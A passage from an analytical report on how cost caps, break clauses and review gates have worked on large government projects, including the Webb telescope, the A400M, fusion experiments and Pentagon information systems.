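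On 26 March 2018 NASA told Congress that it would probably breach the cap. By June it had a new estimate of $8.803 billion and a new launch date of March 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The James Webb Space Telescope* (2018). The estimate was 10 per cent over the cap and about twice the 2009 baseline of $4.381 billion for the same work. NASA would have to stop work on the telescope unless Congress acted by late September 2019.

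The House science committee held hearings on the James Webb Space Telescope on 25 and 26 July 2018, and there was little doubt that the project would continue. *House Hearing Gives JWST Lots Of Love, But Tough Love for Northrop Grumman* (2018) reports that NASA had already spent more than $7 billion and that an independent review board unanimously wanted to continue. Lamar Smith, the committee's chairman, calculated that Webb now cost 19 times its original estimate and would launch 14 years late, but he and his colleagues mostly asked who should pay.

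Northrop Grumman refused to cover the overrun of about $800 million because its contract entitled it to recover its costs. But it agreed to put its earned and future fees at risk until the telescope worked in orbit.

Other NASA missions were likely to bear part of the cost. Thomas (2018) reports in *Science Committee Probes Webb Space Telescope's Cost Cap Breach* that NASA expected to need almost $500 million more in 2020 and 2021. NASA's Administrator, Jim Bridenstine, recommended delaying the next large space telescope until Webb was finished. One committee member, Dana Rohrabacher, objected that the real question was whether Webb was worth all the projects NASA could not fund because of it. The cap did not help answer this, since it measured Webb's cost without accounting for the value of the projects Webb displaced.

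In the annual spending law of 15 February 2019, about seven months before the deadline, Congress raised Webb's cap to just over $8.8 billion, NASA's latest estimate. The accompanying report criticised "overall poor basic workmanship". It warned that if Webb broke the new cap, NASA would "have to find cost savings or cancel the mission", according to Foust (2019), in *House Spending Bill Fires Warning Shot at James Webb Space Telescope*. Congress had made nearly the same threat in 2011 and chose not to carry it out when it raised the cap.

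Webb launched on 25 December 2021, nine months later than planned in 2018, but NASA stayed within the second cap. The telescope unfolded without serious trouble and began scientific work in July 2022. It has since found galaxies that existed less than 300 million years after the Big Bang and detected carbon dioxide in the atmosphere of a planet outside the solar system.

The 2018 breach counts as "reached and waived" on the outcome scale. However, the first cap may have slowed cost growth before Webb exceeded it. The estimated lifetime cost rose from $1 billion to $8.835 billion in the ten years before the cap, and by only 9 per cent, to $9.663 billion, in the seven years after it. The cap doesn't explain all of the slowdown, because the 2011 plan also gave Webb a much larger and more realistic budget, which it was less likely to overrun. Still, NASA's managers knew that another overrun would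 mean more hearings and a vote, and this may have made them more careful.

### The A400M's break clause

A break clause should be easier to use than a cost cap, because the buyer already has a contractual right to leave. The A400M's clause, as written, was unusually favourable to the buyers. In May 2003, OCCAR, a European agency for joint arms projects, signed a contract for 180 of the aircraft on behalf of Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom, at a fixed price of about €20 billion in total. The buyers could cancel the contract and get their money back if the first flight, due in January 2008, was more than 14 months late.

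The test was easy to apply because an aircraft has either flown or not. Nobody had to argue about estimates or baselines, and no one disputed the breach. But the test measured what the buyers wanted less well. A German defence ministry spokesman said that the delivery date mattered to Germany, not the first flight, according to Bruxelles2's *The Airbus A400M* (2009). A manufacturer could in principle have satisfied the clause by flying an aircraft still years from being useful.

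The A400M had not yet flown when the deadline passed on 31 March 2009. The immediate cause was its engine control software. According to FlightGlobal (2009), the engine makers had found that they could not document the software's development well enough to meet European civil standards, and had to start again.

The governments had already decided not to use their new right straight away. AFP's *Airbus military jet buyers delay cancellation date* (2009) reported that their defence ministers met in Prague on 12 March and agreed to a three-month moratorium. They later extended it to the end of July. On 24 July they agreed to keep the contract and negotiate until the end of the year.

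According to the *First half-year 2009 Financial Report* (2009) of EADS, the parent company of Airbus, OCCAR could cancel the whole contract only with a unanimous mandate from the seven governments. A single country could cancel only individual aircraft that were substantially delayed, and get back its advance payments on those. Press reports often gave the impression of a much broader right, that each country could leave if it wished.

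Unanimity was unlikely because the governments wanted different things. Britain was the most willing to leave. It had ordered only 25 A400Ms and already owned six large C-17s and more than 20 smaller C-130Js, both American transport aircraft. *The End for the Airbus A400M?* (Lange, 2009) concluded that Britain could certainly live without the A400M. France had ordered 50 and faced a serious shortage of transport aircraft. Germany had ordered 60 and had a large industrial stake in the programme, though its existing fleet could last until at least 2015. Spain's defence minister stressed the need for a strong European defence industry.

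#### What leaving would have cost

Cancellation would have severely damaged EADS, which would have had to repay about €6.0 billion. That was most of the €7.0 billion in cash the group held at the end of June 2009, and about half of its €11.9 billion in equity. Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, also warned that about 40,000 European jobs depended on the programme.

The ordinary penalties for lateness were much smaller, and the contract gave the buyers little between these and the catastrophic penalty. The manufacturer owed 0.02 per cent of an aircraft's base price for each day of delay, up to a maximum of 6 per cent, which it would reach after 300 days. EADS put the total at €1.3 billion if every aircraft was more than ten months late.

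The buyers would have recovered their money but had no aircraft. In February 2009, French senators Masseret and Gautier (2009) estimated in *conditions financières et industrielles de mise en œuvre du programme A400 M* that France's 50 A400Ms would cost €8 billion, compared with about €12 billion for a similar capacity of about 100 C-130Js and a few C-17s. France would also have had to wait several years for the C-130Js.

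The €4 billion gap depended heavily on the exchange rate. The senators converted the American prices at one dollar to the euro, which they took as the long-run rate. At the end of June 2009 a euro was worth $1.41, and at that rate the American fleet would have cost about €8.5 billion, hardly more than the A400Ms. France still had reasons to stay, but a much higher price for the alternative may not have been one of them.

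Another reason, which the senators stated openly, was that they wanted to penalise EADS for underestimating the risks but not to weaken a company they regarded as part of Europe's sovereignty. This made the break clause a poor threat, because some of the buyers were less willing to use it the more it would damage EADS.

#### How it ended

The A400M first flew on 11 December 2009, nearly two years late. By then its manufacturer, Airbus, was threatening to leave the programme. *The €20bn plane that may not fly* (Arnott, 2010) reports that Airbus was spending an estimated €100 million a month on development and gave the governments until the end of January to agree to new terms. The company was reportedly asking for another €5 billion, or to supply fewer aircraft for the same money.

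The two sides reached an outline deal in March 2010. As EADS (2010) announced, the governments would:

- pay €2 billion more for the aircraft;
- waive all damages for the delays so far;
- provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales; and
- make some of their payments earlier.

EADS took a further loss of €1.8 billion on the programme, on top of about €2.5 billion that it had already set aside.

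The buyers gave up a lot, since under the original contract they owed nothing extra and could have claimed damages. But they paid less than Airbus had reportedly demanded. Their right to cancel may have helped them get that reduction, but so may the billions EADS had already spent on an aircraft it couldn't finish without its customers. It is unclear from the negotiations how much each factor mattered.

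Defaiya's *A400M Contract Amendment Signed* (2011) reports that the seven countries' order had fallen to 170 by the time the parties signed the amended contract in April 2011. France received its first aircraft in 2013, four years late. The parties rebaselined the contract again in 2019, and Janes reports that Airbus took another €1.2 billion in charges on the programme. The outcome was "reached and restructured", after the governments had repeatedly put off using their right for a year.

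One customer outside the seven, South Africa, did cancel its order for eight aircraft in 2009, blaming the delays and a steep rise in price. It could decide alone, and its departure did not threaten the programme.

### Concorde, which had no break clause

In a treaty of November 1962, Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. The treaty had no break clause. By most accounts, the British wanted a binding commitment because they feared France might drop out.

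A Labour government took office in Britain in October 1964, found the public finances in poor shape, and told France that it wanted to review the project urgently. France refused to abandon it. The British government's lawyers advised that if Britain withdrew alone, France could take it to the International Court of Justice and claim damages. In January 1965 Britain announced that it would stay in.

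The estimated cost of developing Concorde rose from £150 million to £170 million in 1962 to more than £1 billion. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the British and French national airlines. The United States, which had no treaty partner, cancelled its own supersonic airliner in 1971.

Concorde falls outside the outcome scale because it had no limit that it could reach. A break clause might well have ended the project in 1964, when Britain wanted to leave and was held back in large part by the treaty. But a clause like the A400M's, which required every partner's consent, would have been useless to Britain, because France would have refused. Britain was in a similar position on the A400M in 2009, when it was the partner most willing to leave but could not cancel the contract by itself.

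### Missions that NASA did stop

The clearest case of a NASA gate working as designed is the Gravity and Extreme Magnetism Small Explorer (GEMS), a small X-ray telescope for studying black holes and neutron stars. NASA had chosen it in a competition with a fixed cost cap. When GEMS reached key decision point C in May 2012, independent estimates put its cost 20 to 30 per cent over the cap, and NASA did not let it proceed. GEMS would have been too cheap for the 30 per cent rule to apply, so the decision was NASA's own. NASA launched a different telescope to do similar science in 2021.

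NASA cancelled Dawn, a probe designed to orbit two large bodies in the asteroid belt, on 2 March 2006. Its estimated cost had risen from $373 million to $446 million, about 20 per cent, and its propulsion system had technical problems. The laboratory that managed the mission appealed, and NASA reviewed the decision and reinstated Dawn on 27 March.

NASA had spent about $257 million on Dawn. Cancelling it would have saved roughly $175 million of the $189 million still to be spent, because closing it down would have cost about $14 million. The second review found that the engineers had made good progress on the technical problems. Dawn launched in 2007 and became the first spacecraft to orbit two bodies beyond the Earth and Moon. Its outcome was "reached and stopped" for 25 days, and "reached and waived" after that.

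NASA's VIPER rover is the best example of the 30 per cent threshold contributing to a cancellation. NASA had committed to a cost of $433.5 million, but by 2024 the estimate was $609.6 million. The overrun led to an internal review of whether to continue, and in July 2024 NASA announced that it would stop. By then the rover was fully assembled and NASA had spent about $450 million. It expected the cancellation to save at least $84 million.

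The statutory default played no direct part, because NASA acted long before the 18 months were up and Congress never had to vote. The 30 per cent line prompted officials to ask whether the rover was still worth its remaining cost. But the cancellation didn't last. Many scientists and some members of Congress objected, and in September 2025 NASA hired Blue Origin to carry the finished rover to the Moon in late 2027, for up to $190 million. That is more than twice the minimum NASA had said the cancellation would save.

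NASA also cancelled OSAM-1, a spacecraft for refuelling satellites in orbit, in 2024 after an independent review. It was a much larger project, with an expected cost of about $2 billion, and NASA had already rebaselined it once. NASA cited technical problems and the lack of a committed partner as well as cost and delay, so it is hard to say how much any limit contributed to the decision.

### Stopped without crossing a limit

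Mars Sample Return became far too expensive without ever breaching the 30 per cent rule. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring back rocks that a rover was collecting on Mars. A 2022 survey of scientific priorities assumed a cost of $5.3 billion. In September 2023 an independent review estimated $8 billion to $11 billion.

The project was still in formulation, so it had no baseline to which the rule could apply. That July, Senate appropriators had told NASA in a committee report to fit the mission within $5.3 billion, propose a smaller one, or face cancellation. This instruction from one committee was not a cap in law, and Congress continued to fund the work while NASA looked for cheaper designs. In January 2026 Congress ended its support for the existing programme.

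Mars Sample Return was clearly stopped mainly because of cost, but no binding limit forced the decision, so it counts as "stopped for another reason" on the outcome scale. This label is somewhat artificial, since the Senate committee's figure may have increased the pressure on NASA. The case shows that this category can include projects stopped because of cost.

Gateway was to be a small space station orbiting the Moon, part of NASA's Artemis programme to return astronauts there. In February and March 2026 NASA changed its plans for Artemis and paused work on three projects, including Gateway. GAO reports that the agency wanted to concentrate on building infrastructure on the Moon's surface instead. Neither a cost limit nor a failed review caused the pause.

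The White House has also tried to stop projects on a much larger scale than any of these rules have. Its budget request for 2026 proposed cancelling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects, but Congress generally kept NASA's funding stable.

### Are smaller missions easier to stop?

| Project | Rough cost | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | under $0.2 billion | Cost cap, checked at a gate | Reached and stopped |
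| Dawn | $0.4 billion | Cost cap | Reached and stopped, then waived |
| VIPER | $0.6 billion | 30 per cent rule | Reached and stopped, later revived |
| ICESat-2 | $1 billion | 30 per cent rule | Reached and waived |
| OSAM-1 | $2 billion | Committed cost and date | Stopped, causes mixed |
| Space Launch System | $9 billion | 30 per cent rule | Reached and waived |
| Webb | $10 billion | 30 per cent rule, then $8 billion cap | Reached and waived, twice |
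| A400M | €20 billion | First flight 14 months late | Reached and restructured |
| Mars Sample Return | $8–11 billion | None that was binding | Stopped for another reason |
| Gateway | several billion dollars | None reached | Paused for another reason |
| Concorde | over £1 billion | None | Outside the scale |

The table fits the idea that limits stop small missions more often than large ones. Seven projects crossed a limit, excluding OSAM-1, whose cancellation had mixed causes. Three of the seven cost less than $1 billion, including GEMS and VIPER, the only two that NASA cancelled without reversing the decision within weeks. If size made no difference, both cancellations would fall among the three small projects about one time in seven. That would be weak evidence even from a fair sample, and this sample is not fair, because large projects that survive a crisis are much better known than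 small ones that do.

Large and small missions also differ in other ways that could explain the pattern. NASA officials can end a small mission themselves, whereas Congress or several governments decide whether to end a large one, with jobs and contracts in mind. Small missions are easier to replace too. NASA selects many of them through regular competitions, so it can drop one and fund the next proposal, but it had no comparable replacement for the Webb telescope.

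Timing may matter as much as size. NASA stopped GEMS at the gate before development, when little work would be lost. Webb was at least 80 per cent paid for when it breached its cap in 2018, so completing it cost much less than the headline figure suggested. VIPER is the main exception, since NASA cancelled it after building it, but NASA later reversed that decision.

GAO has reviewed NASA's major projects every year since 2009, and its reports record baselines and overruns that could support a better test. A researcher could list every project that crossed the 30 per cent line, how much it had left to spend, and whether it was cancelled. GAO's reviews leave out missions below $250 million, which NASA may be most willing to stop, so those would need a separate search.

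## What happened when fusion projects missed their budgets and deadlines?

The US Department of Energy cancelled a partly built fusion experiment in 2008, after its estimated cost had risen by two-thirds. The National Ignition Facility, a far larger project in the same department, missed its main deadline in 2012 but continued, because Congress had asked only for a report if it missed the deadline. It reached its goal ten years later. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, has missed several target dates, and its members have agreed to new ones.

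Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Ignition is the point at which the reactions heat the fuel enough to keep the burn spreading. For laser fusion, the National Research Council defines it as a gain above one, meaning the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered to the target. If 2 megajoules of laser light produce 3 megajoules of fusion energy, the gain is 1.5. The calculation excludes the electricity that powers the lasers, which is far greater than the energy of the light they deliver.

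The Energy Department approves its large projects in five steps called critical decisions. Officials approve the need for the project (CD-0), the choice of design and a cost range (CD-1), the baseline (CD-2), the start of construction (CD-3) and the finished facility (CD-4). If a project cannot meet its baseline, a department official must approve a new one.

### The stellarator that the department cancelled

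The National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX) is the clearest case of a fusion project that ended because of a limit. A stellarator uses twisted magnet coils to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a ring. The more common tokamak has a simpler shape and confines the plasma better, but a stellarator sustains it better. Physicists at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory hoped to build a compact machine that did both well. Its 18 main coils had to fit together very precisely.

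Rej and Strykowsky (2009), in *National Compact Stellarator Experiment Project Closeout Report*, give the history of its estimated capital cost:

| Estimate | Capital cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Concept design, 2002 | $73.5 million | June 2007 |
| First baseline, February 2004 | $86.3 million | May 2008 |
| Second baseline, July 2005 | $92.4 million | July 2009 |
| Proposal, August 2007 | $132 million | December 2011 |
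| Proposal, April 2008 | $160.6 million | August 2013 |

Other project costs added roughly $10 million, so the 2005 baseline came to $102 million in total and the last estimate to $170 million.

The department approved the second baseline after budget constraints had forced it to change the project's funding. By late 2006 the project was clearly going to miss that baseline too, but the department did not cancel the project then. It held reviews for about 18 months, and in early 2008 it told the project team to draft a third baseline.

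Reviewers examined the draft that April. According to the Department of Energy's *Technical, Cost, Schedule, ES&H, and Management Review of the National Compact Stellarator* (2008), the laboratory had finished 16 of the 18 main coils. But it had barely designed the cryostat, the insulated vessel that keeps the magnets cold, and the reviewers thought the design was too vague for a credible cost estimate. They found that more design work remained than was usual for a project that had passed its baseline gate four years earlier. The estimated cost of finishing the machine had also risen by $29 million since the previous August.

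The reviewers asked the project to send a plan for fixing the problems by 1 May and to resubmit its proposal. They did not recommend cancellation, but on 22 May the department announced that it would close the project. The department's under secretary for science issued a statement that day, *Future of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL)* (Orbach, 2008), in which he cited the rising cost, the delays and the remaining uncertainty. He added that the project had not met the requirements for a new baseline.

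The project had spent about $92 million on the machine by then, according to Physics Today's *US stellarator aborted* (2008). It was 62 per cent complete, and Rej and Strykowsky later estimated that finishing it would cost another $73.3 million and take 55 months.

The outcome was "reached and stopped", but the size of the overrun does not fully explain it. The department had known about an overrun since 2006, and in early 2008 it was still willing to consider a new baseline. It probably changed its mind because the price kept rising and its reviewers did not trust the latest figure. The Pentagon was more lenient with the unsettled estimates for its Sentinel missile.

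The earlier gates worked less well. Rej and Strykowsky blame the overruns partly on setting the baseline too early, underestimating technical risk and having too few staff. An outside committee had judged the project ready for its baseline gate, and the department let construction start seven months later. A stricter gate in 2004 might have revealed the real cost before the department had spent most of the $92 million.

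### Why the department could stop it

NCSX was probably easier to cancel because it was small. It was in the same price range as GEMS, the X-ray telescope that NASA stopped at a gate review, and the Department of Energy could make the decision itself.

The laboratory had another machine, the National Spherical Torus Experiment (NSTX), which was already running and producing results. Orbach argued that finishing the stellarator would have forced the department to close NSTX early, leaving a gap in the laboratory's research. Cancelling the stellarator left Princeton with a working machine and planned upgrades, so the laboratory's managers had much less reason to fight the decision than if it had left them with nothing.

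The third pressure was ITER, which Orbach called the highest priority of the US fusion programme. ITER is a tokamak, and NSTX is closely related to one, so experiments on NSTX could help ITER more directly. ITER also competed with other fusion work for money. By 2011 the department expected to request $300 million to $400 million a year for ITER from 2014 to 2016, while the Senate Appropriations Committee was recommending about $335 million for the whole fusion energy programme. Fusion Power Associates' *Senate Appropriations Committee Marks Up FY12 Budget* (2011) reports the committee's warning that ITER could consume almost all of the programme's budget.

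It is hard to say how much each factor mattered. NCSX would probably have continued without the overrun, because the department had supported it since 2001. Without NSTX, the department might have given the project another chance to produce a credible estimate. Stewart Prager, who chaired the department's fusion advisory committee, told Physics Today that the cancellation was a scientific loss but justified given the cost.

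As part of the closure, the laboratory finished the coils, stored the main components and documented the design in case a later programme returned to it.

### What Congress required of the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, cost $3.5 billion and began operating in 2009. It fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which turns the light into X-rays that crush a capsule of fusion fuel. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, funds it largely to study weapons without test explosions.

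The last of the seven main milestones in the NNSA's ignition campaign was a gain of 1 by the end of the 2012 financial year, on 30 September (Quintenz, 2012, *Inertial Fusion in NNSA*). *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012) reports that a scientific panel in 2005 thought ignition unlikely in the first experiments, then planned for 2010. In July 2012 another review called ignition by the end of that year "highly unlikely".

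In September 2011 the Senate Appropriations Committee told the NNSA to submit a report by 30 November 2012 if the facility's gain had not passed 1 by the deadline. The report had to explain the obstacles, set out a plan with a revised schedule, and describe the effect on the weapons programme. Congress had not threatened to close the facility if it missed the deadline.

In 2012 the House Armed Services Committee proposed a tougher measure. It would have let the NNSA spend only half of its ignition money until the agency either certified ignition or submitted a report, so a report alone would have released the rest (AIP's FYI, *House Defense Authorization Bill on National Ignition Facility*, 2012). The legislators who negotiated the final law omitted the clause and noted that the NNSA had already submitted its report (AIP's FYI, *FY 2013 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2013).

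The House Appropriations Committee sounded stricter, writing that the facility's considerable costs "will not have been warranted" if it served only as a platform for routine physics experiments. But in the same document it recommended $20 million more for the wider laser and pulsed-power fusion programme than the government had requested, according to *FY 2013 Appropriations Committee Reports* (AIP's FYI, 2012).

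The 2012 deadline was therefore a target with a reporting requirement, not a stopping criterion, so NIF's survival is not an example of Congress waiving one.

### After the missed deadline

The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition. The laser had exceeded its design energy of 1.8 megajoules, but the fuel reached only half the pressure needed for ignition according to the models. The laboratory had met five of the seven milestones, missing ignition and alpha heating, an intermediate stage at which the products of fusion start to heat the fuel significantly.

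The NNSA did not extend the campaign. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reports that ignition experiments had taken up about 80 per cent of the facility's time for two years and would now get less than half. In the plan it sent to Congress, the NNSA gave 40 per cent of shots in 2013 to ignition, 50 per cent to weapons-related research and 10 per cent to basic science. According to *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012), the NNSA thought it too early to say whether the facility could ever achieve ignition, and would reassess the programme at the end of the 2015 financial year.

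The change was still in place in the 2016 financial year, when 146 of the facility's 417 shots, or 35 per cent, went towards fusion and energy gain, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*. The facility's budget for 2014 fell by $50 million to $329 million, which Laser Focus World's *2014 laser fusion budgets* attributes partly to the missed deadline and partly to an exceptionally tight budget.

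NIF was in a much stronger position than NCSX because it was already built and weapons scientists wanted to use it whether or not it achieved ignition. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, officials had told auditors that missing the 2012 date would not immediately harm the weapons programme, though the consequences would grow over time. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reports that a review panel also opposed cutting the programme, arguing that deadlines for scientific discoveries are often unrealistic.

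By May 2016 the NNSA had become more doubtful, writing in a review that the question was "if" the facility could reach ignition in its current form, "and not when". It knew of no target design or approach that would guarantee success, and set a new goal of finding out by 2020 whether ignition was feasible. *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (AIP's FYI, 2016) quotes Stephen Bodner, a former head of a rival laser programme, as saying that the review confirmed his 1995 prediction that instabilities would prevent ignition.

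NIF proved him wrong on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The result passed the threshold set in 1997, according to Herrmann's *Achieving Fusion Ignition on the National Ignition Facility* (2023). Six more ignition shots between July 2023 and February 2025 produced between 2.4 and 5.2 megajoules, according to *Igniting the future*, by the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM. In April 2025 a shot produced 8.6 megajoules with a gain of 4.13, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026). The laboratory still cited that yield as its record in March 2026.

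The facility has since had to limit its laser to 1.9 megajoules because of damage to its optics. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, blames delayed maintenance funding and says that engineers are refurbishing the worst-affected beamlines. In April, the NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade that should raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. Brunton expects the upgraded facility to start work in 2032, given enough funding, and to produce more than 30 megajoules per shot.

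If Congress had required the facility to close in 2012, it would have closed a decade before it succeeded. Officials said that year that it cost roughly $290 million a year to operate. At that rate, ten more years would cost about $2.9 billion, although much of that money paid for weapons research that the NNSA wanted anyway.

Missing the deadline may even have helped the ignition effort. The House Armed Services Committee had urged the NNSA to slow its ignition experiments and improve its models, and the NNSA's new plan took much the same approach. In its 2016 review, the NNSA blamed the campaign's failure on unreliable models and a "failed approach to scientific program management". By then it had better diagnostics, and the laboratory had demonstrated alpha heating. Nobody can tell whether ignition would have come sooner if the original campaign had continued, but its models turned out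 to be wrong.

### A mothballed machine and a moving schedule

An earlier fusion project at Livermore, the $372 million Mirror Fusion Test Facility, ended without missing any such deadline. The Energy Department mothballed the large magnetic device on its completion in February 1986, without running any fusion experiments, because the budget for magnetic fusion was shrinking. No cost limit or failed review forced the decision, so the facility counts as "stopped for another reason".

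The United States also left ITER under budget pressure in the late 1990s, when Congress refused to keep funding the American share of the design work. Its departure pushed the remaining partners to cut costs, and they adopted a smaller, cheaper design. The project continued, and the United States rejoined in 2003.

ITER's schedule has changed at least three times since then:

| Schedule | First plasma or start of research | Deuterium-tritium operation |
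|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | 2026 |
| 2010 revision | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 baseline | End of 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | 2039 |

The first two rows come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The start dates are not strictly comparable, because the 2016 baseline was for a brief, low-energy test in 2025, while the current one is for 27 months of research with a more complete machine. The date for deuterium-tritium operation is a fairer measure, and it has slipped by 13 years. In a presentation on the new baseline, Becoulet attributes the latest delays to late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the Covid pandemic and "unrealistic plans".

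Rebaselining has made ITER's official figures look much better. In November 2025 the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget, according to ITER (2025), but only against the 2024 baseline. According to ITER (2026), it was still working to that baseline in June 2026, when representatives of all seven members attended a meeting of its governing council.

The treaty that ITER's members signed in 2006 contains a weak break clause. Any member except the host, the European Union, may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost. Governments frustrated by the delays would therefore save little on construction by leaving, and they would lose their part in the research.

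### Paying fusion companies by milestone

The Energy Department now supports some private fusion companies under terms that make the support easier to end. In May 2023 it chose eight companies for its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, with $46 million for the first 18 months. Each company agrees technical and business milestones with the department, which pays only after confirming that the company has met one. If a company misses a milestone, the department by default doesn't pay.

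It is unclear whether the department has dropped any company for missing a milestone. A company that misses one can carry on with its investors' money, and the department may agree to change the milestone, so a failure need not become public.

The department modelled the scheme on a NASA programme for private cargo flights to the International Space Station. In 2007 NASA did drop a company from that programme, Rocketplane Kistler, after the company missed a financing milestone. NASA had paid it about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and used the remaining money to bring in a competitor, Orbital Sciences. Stopping was easier because NASA had paid only for completed milestones and had another company ready to do the work.

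## Have review gates stopped failing government computing projects?

Review gates have seldom stopped government computing projects by themselves. When the US Air Force's new logistics system breached a legal time limit in 2010, the Pentagon restructured it and did not cancel it until 2012, after spending about $1 billion. Britain began dismantling its national programme for health records in 2011, a year after a new government rejected the policy behind it. Gates look more effective in a current US quantum computing programme, where each decision affects one company rather than the whole programme.

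Governments run two kinds of computing programme. Some build administrative systems for jobs such as paying staff and tracking spare parts. The government always needs those jobs done, so if it cancels the new system it must keep the old one running. Others are research drives, which try to build something that nobody yet knows how to build, and ending one interrupts no existing service.

### The Pentagon's "critical change" rule

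Until Congress repealed it, a law similar to the Nunn-McCurdy Act covered the Defense Department's largest information systems. It applied to systems that cost more than $40 million in any one year, $165 million to acquire, or $520 million over their whole life. GAO's *DOD Major Automated Information Systems* (2016) sets out the limits:

| | Significant change | Critical change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up by 15% to 25% | Up by 25% or more |
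| Delay | Six months to a year | A year or more |
| Performance | Significantly worse than expected | Too poor for the system to work as intended |
| Time to first use | No limit | No decision to deploy fully within five years |

The five years usually ran from milestone A, the gate at which a programme starts work on its technology. After a significant change, the department only had to notify Congress. After a critical change, it had 60 days to evaluate the programme and send Congress a report. The report had to certify much the same things as under Nunn-McCurdy, but the tests were slightly easier to pass. A system could qualify as essential either to national security or to the efficient management of the department. The department did not have to show that the system mattered more than the programmes that would lose money to pay for it. An alternative counted only if it provided equal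 or greater capability at less cost, so officials could ignore a much cheaper system that was slightly less capable.

The default was also weak. If the report was late, the department could not commit money to the programme's major contracts until Congress received it. Nunn-McCurdy had a similar default before 2009.

Eighteen of the 39 systems that GAO examined had a critical change between December 2008 and June 2014. The department certified all 18. Sixteen of the reports were late, five of them by more than 140 days, and the department had no way to check whether those programmes had stopped signing contracts in the meantime. An official said 60 days was too short for a proper evaluation, but GAO replied that two programmes had met that deadline.

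The rule therefore ended none of the 18 programmes when it was supposed to force a decision. GAO did not count how many the department cancelled later, but it was at least one of the 18, or about 6 per cent, because the Air Force's logistics system was cancelled.

The Pentagon could cancel information systems without the rule. GAO's *Schedule Delays and Cost Overruns Plague DOD Automated Information Systems* (1989) describes eight systems whose combined cost had doubled to more than $2 billion. The Pentagon had stopped developing two of them. Eight systems are too few for a fair comparison with the later 18, but they don't suggest that the rule made cancellation more likely.

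The Navy's Common Aviation Command and Control System had a critical change and survived, despite large overruns. By October 2015 its estimated lifetime cost had risen from $347 million to $2 billion, an increase of 477 per cent, and its full deployment was running almost 14 years late. Against a newer baseline from 2010, however, its cost had fallen by 19 per cent. The system was meeting both of its main performance targets, and according to GAO it reached full deployment in December 2020. Its outcome was "reached and restructured".

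In December 2014 Congress downgraded a breach of the five-year limit from a critical change to a significant one. It then repealed the requirement for critical change reports in its defence law for the 2017 financial year.

### The Air Force's logistics system

The Air Force wanted the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) to manage its supplies and maintenance worldwide. It planned to adapt commercial software from Oracle, replace more than 420 older systems and serve over 250,000 people. *Root Cause Analysis of the Expeditionary Combat Support System Program* (Bliss, 2013) reports an Air Force estimate that ECSS was 28 times larger than any comparable system, measured by the number of connections to other systems.

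Bliss, who ran the Pentagon office that investigates failed programmes, was answering two senators who had asked why it took so long to cancel ECSS. The main events were:

- **August 2005:** ECSS passed milestone A. The Air Force planned to deploy it fully by 2010.
- **September 2009:** The Pentagon seriously considered cancelling ECSS, but restructured it and told the Air Force to work only on the first part.
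- **August 2010:** The five-year limit passed without a decision to deploy. The programme reported a critical change in October.
- **Late 2010:** The Pentagon considered cancellation again. It split the first part into four smaller pilots and continued.
- **September 2011:** New performance data showed that the restructured programme was still missing its targets.
- **December 2012:** The Pentagon cancelled ECSS on the Air Force's recommendation.

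By then the Air Force had spent about $1 billion. It estimated that another $1.1 billion would deliver only about a quarter of the original system, and not until 2020.

The 2010 breach counts as "reached and restructured". The cancellation is harder to classify. No rule required it, and the Air Force had another strong reason for it. Congress had set a deadline for the armed forces to have auditable accounts, and in 2010 some Air Force leaders wanted to keep ECSS because it might help them meet that deadline. By 2012 they had realised ECSS would arrive too late and they would have to pay to maintain the old systems anyway. The final outcome is therefore "stopped for another reason".

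The critical change rule still deserves some credit. The restructuring that followed the breach produced the first reliable data on the contractor's performance, which officials used to justify the cancellation.

Bliss also blames optimism, a preference for the status quo and a wish to justify the money already spent. Psychologists have produced the same pattern in experiments on escalation of commitment. The Air Force's presentations made matters worse because, in January 2011, the programme office was still promoting $12.3 billion in benefits from the whole system, although the Pentagon had twice told it to work only on the first part. That part accounted for $677 million of the benefits, or about 5 per cent, and nobody had a current estimate of what the rest of the system would cost.

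### British gateway reviews and red ratings

Britain introduced gateway reviews for major government projects in the early 2000s. In each review, a team from outside the project interviews the people involved for a few days and reports to the official responsible for the project. There are six reviews. The first examines the initial case for the project, and the last checks its benefits after it has opened.

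A red rating, in the reviewers' colour scheme, has never meant "stop". It originally meant that the project's owner should fix the problems immediately. It now means that successful delivery "appears to be unachievable", and that the project may need a smaller scope or a fresh look at whether it is viable. Ministers and senior officials decide what to do with the reviewers' advice. If a department does nothing after a red rating, the project continues.

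The published ratings are a poor guide to how many projects the reviews stop. A red-rated project can disappear from the next year's list because ministers cancelled it, because it finished, or because its department merged it with another. It can also turn amber because its managers solved the problem or because ministers approved a later date and a bigger budget. To produce a useful count, researchers would have to follow each red-rated project to its end and record any changes to its baseline.

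Computing is also a small part of the government's major projects portfolio by value. According to the Office for Value for Money's *Value for money study* (2025), the portfolio's 227 projects had a combined lifetime cost of £834 billion. The 26 information and communications projects accounted for £26 billion of that.

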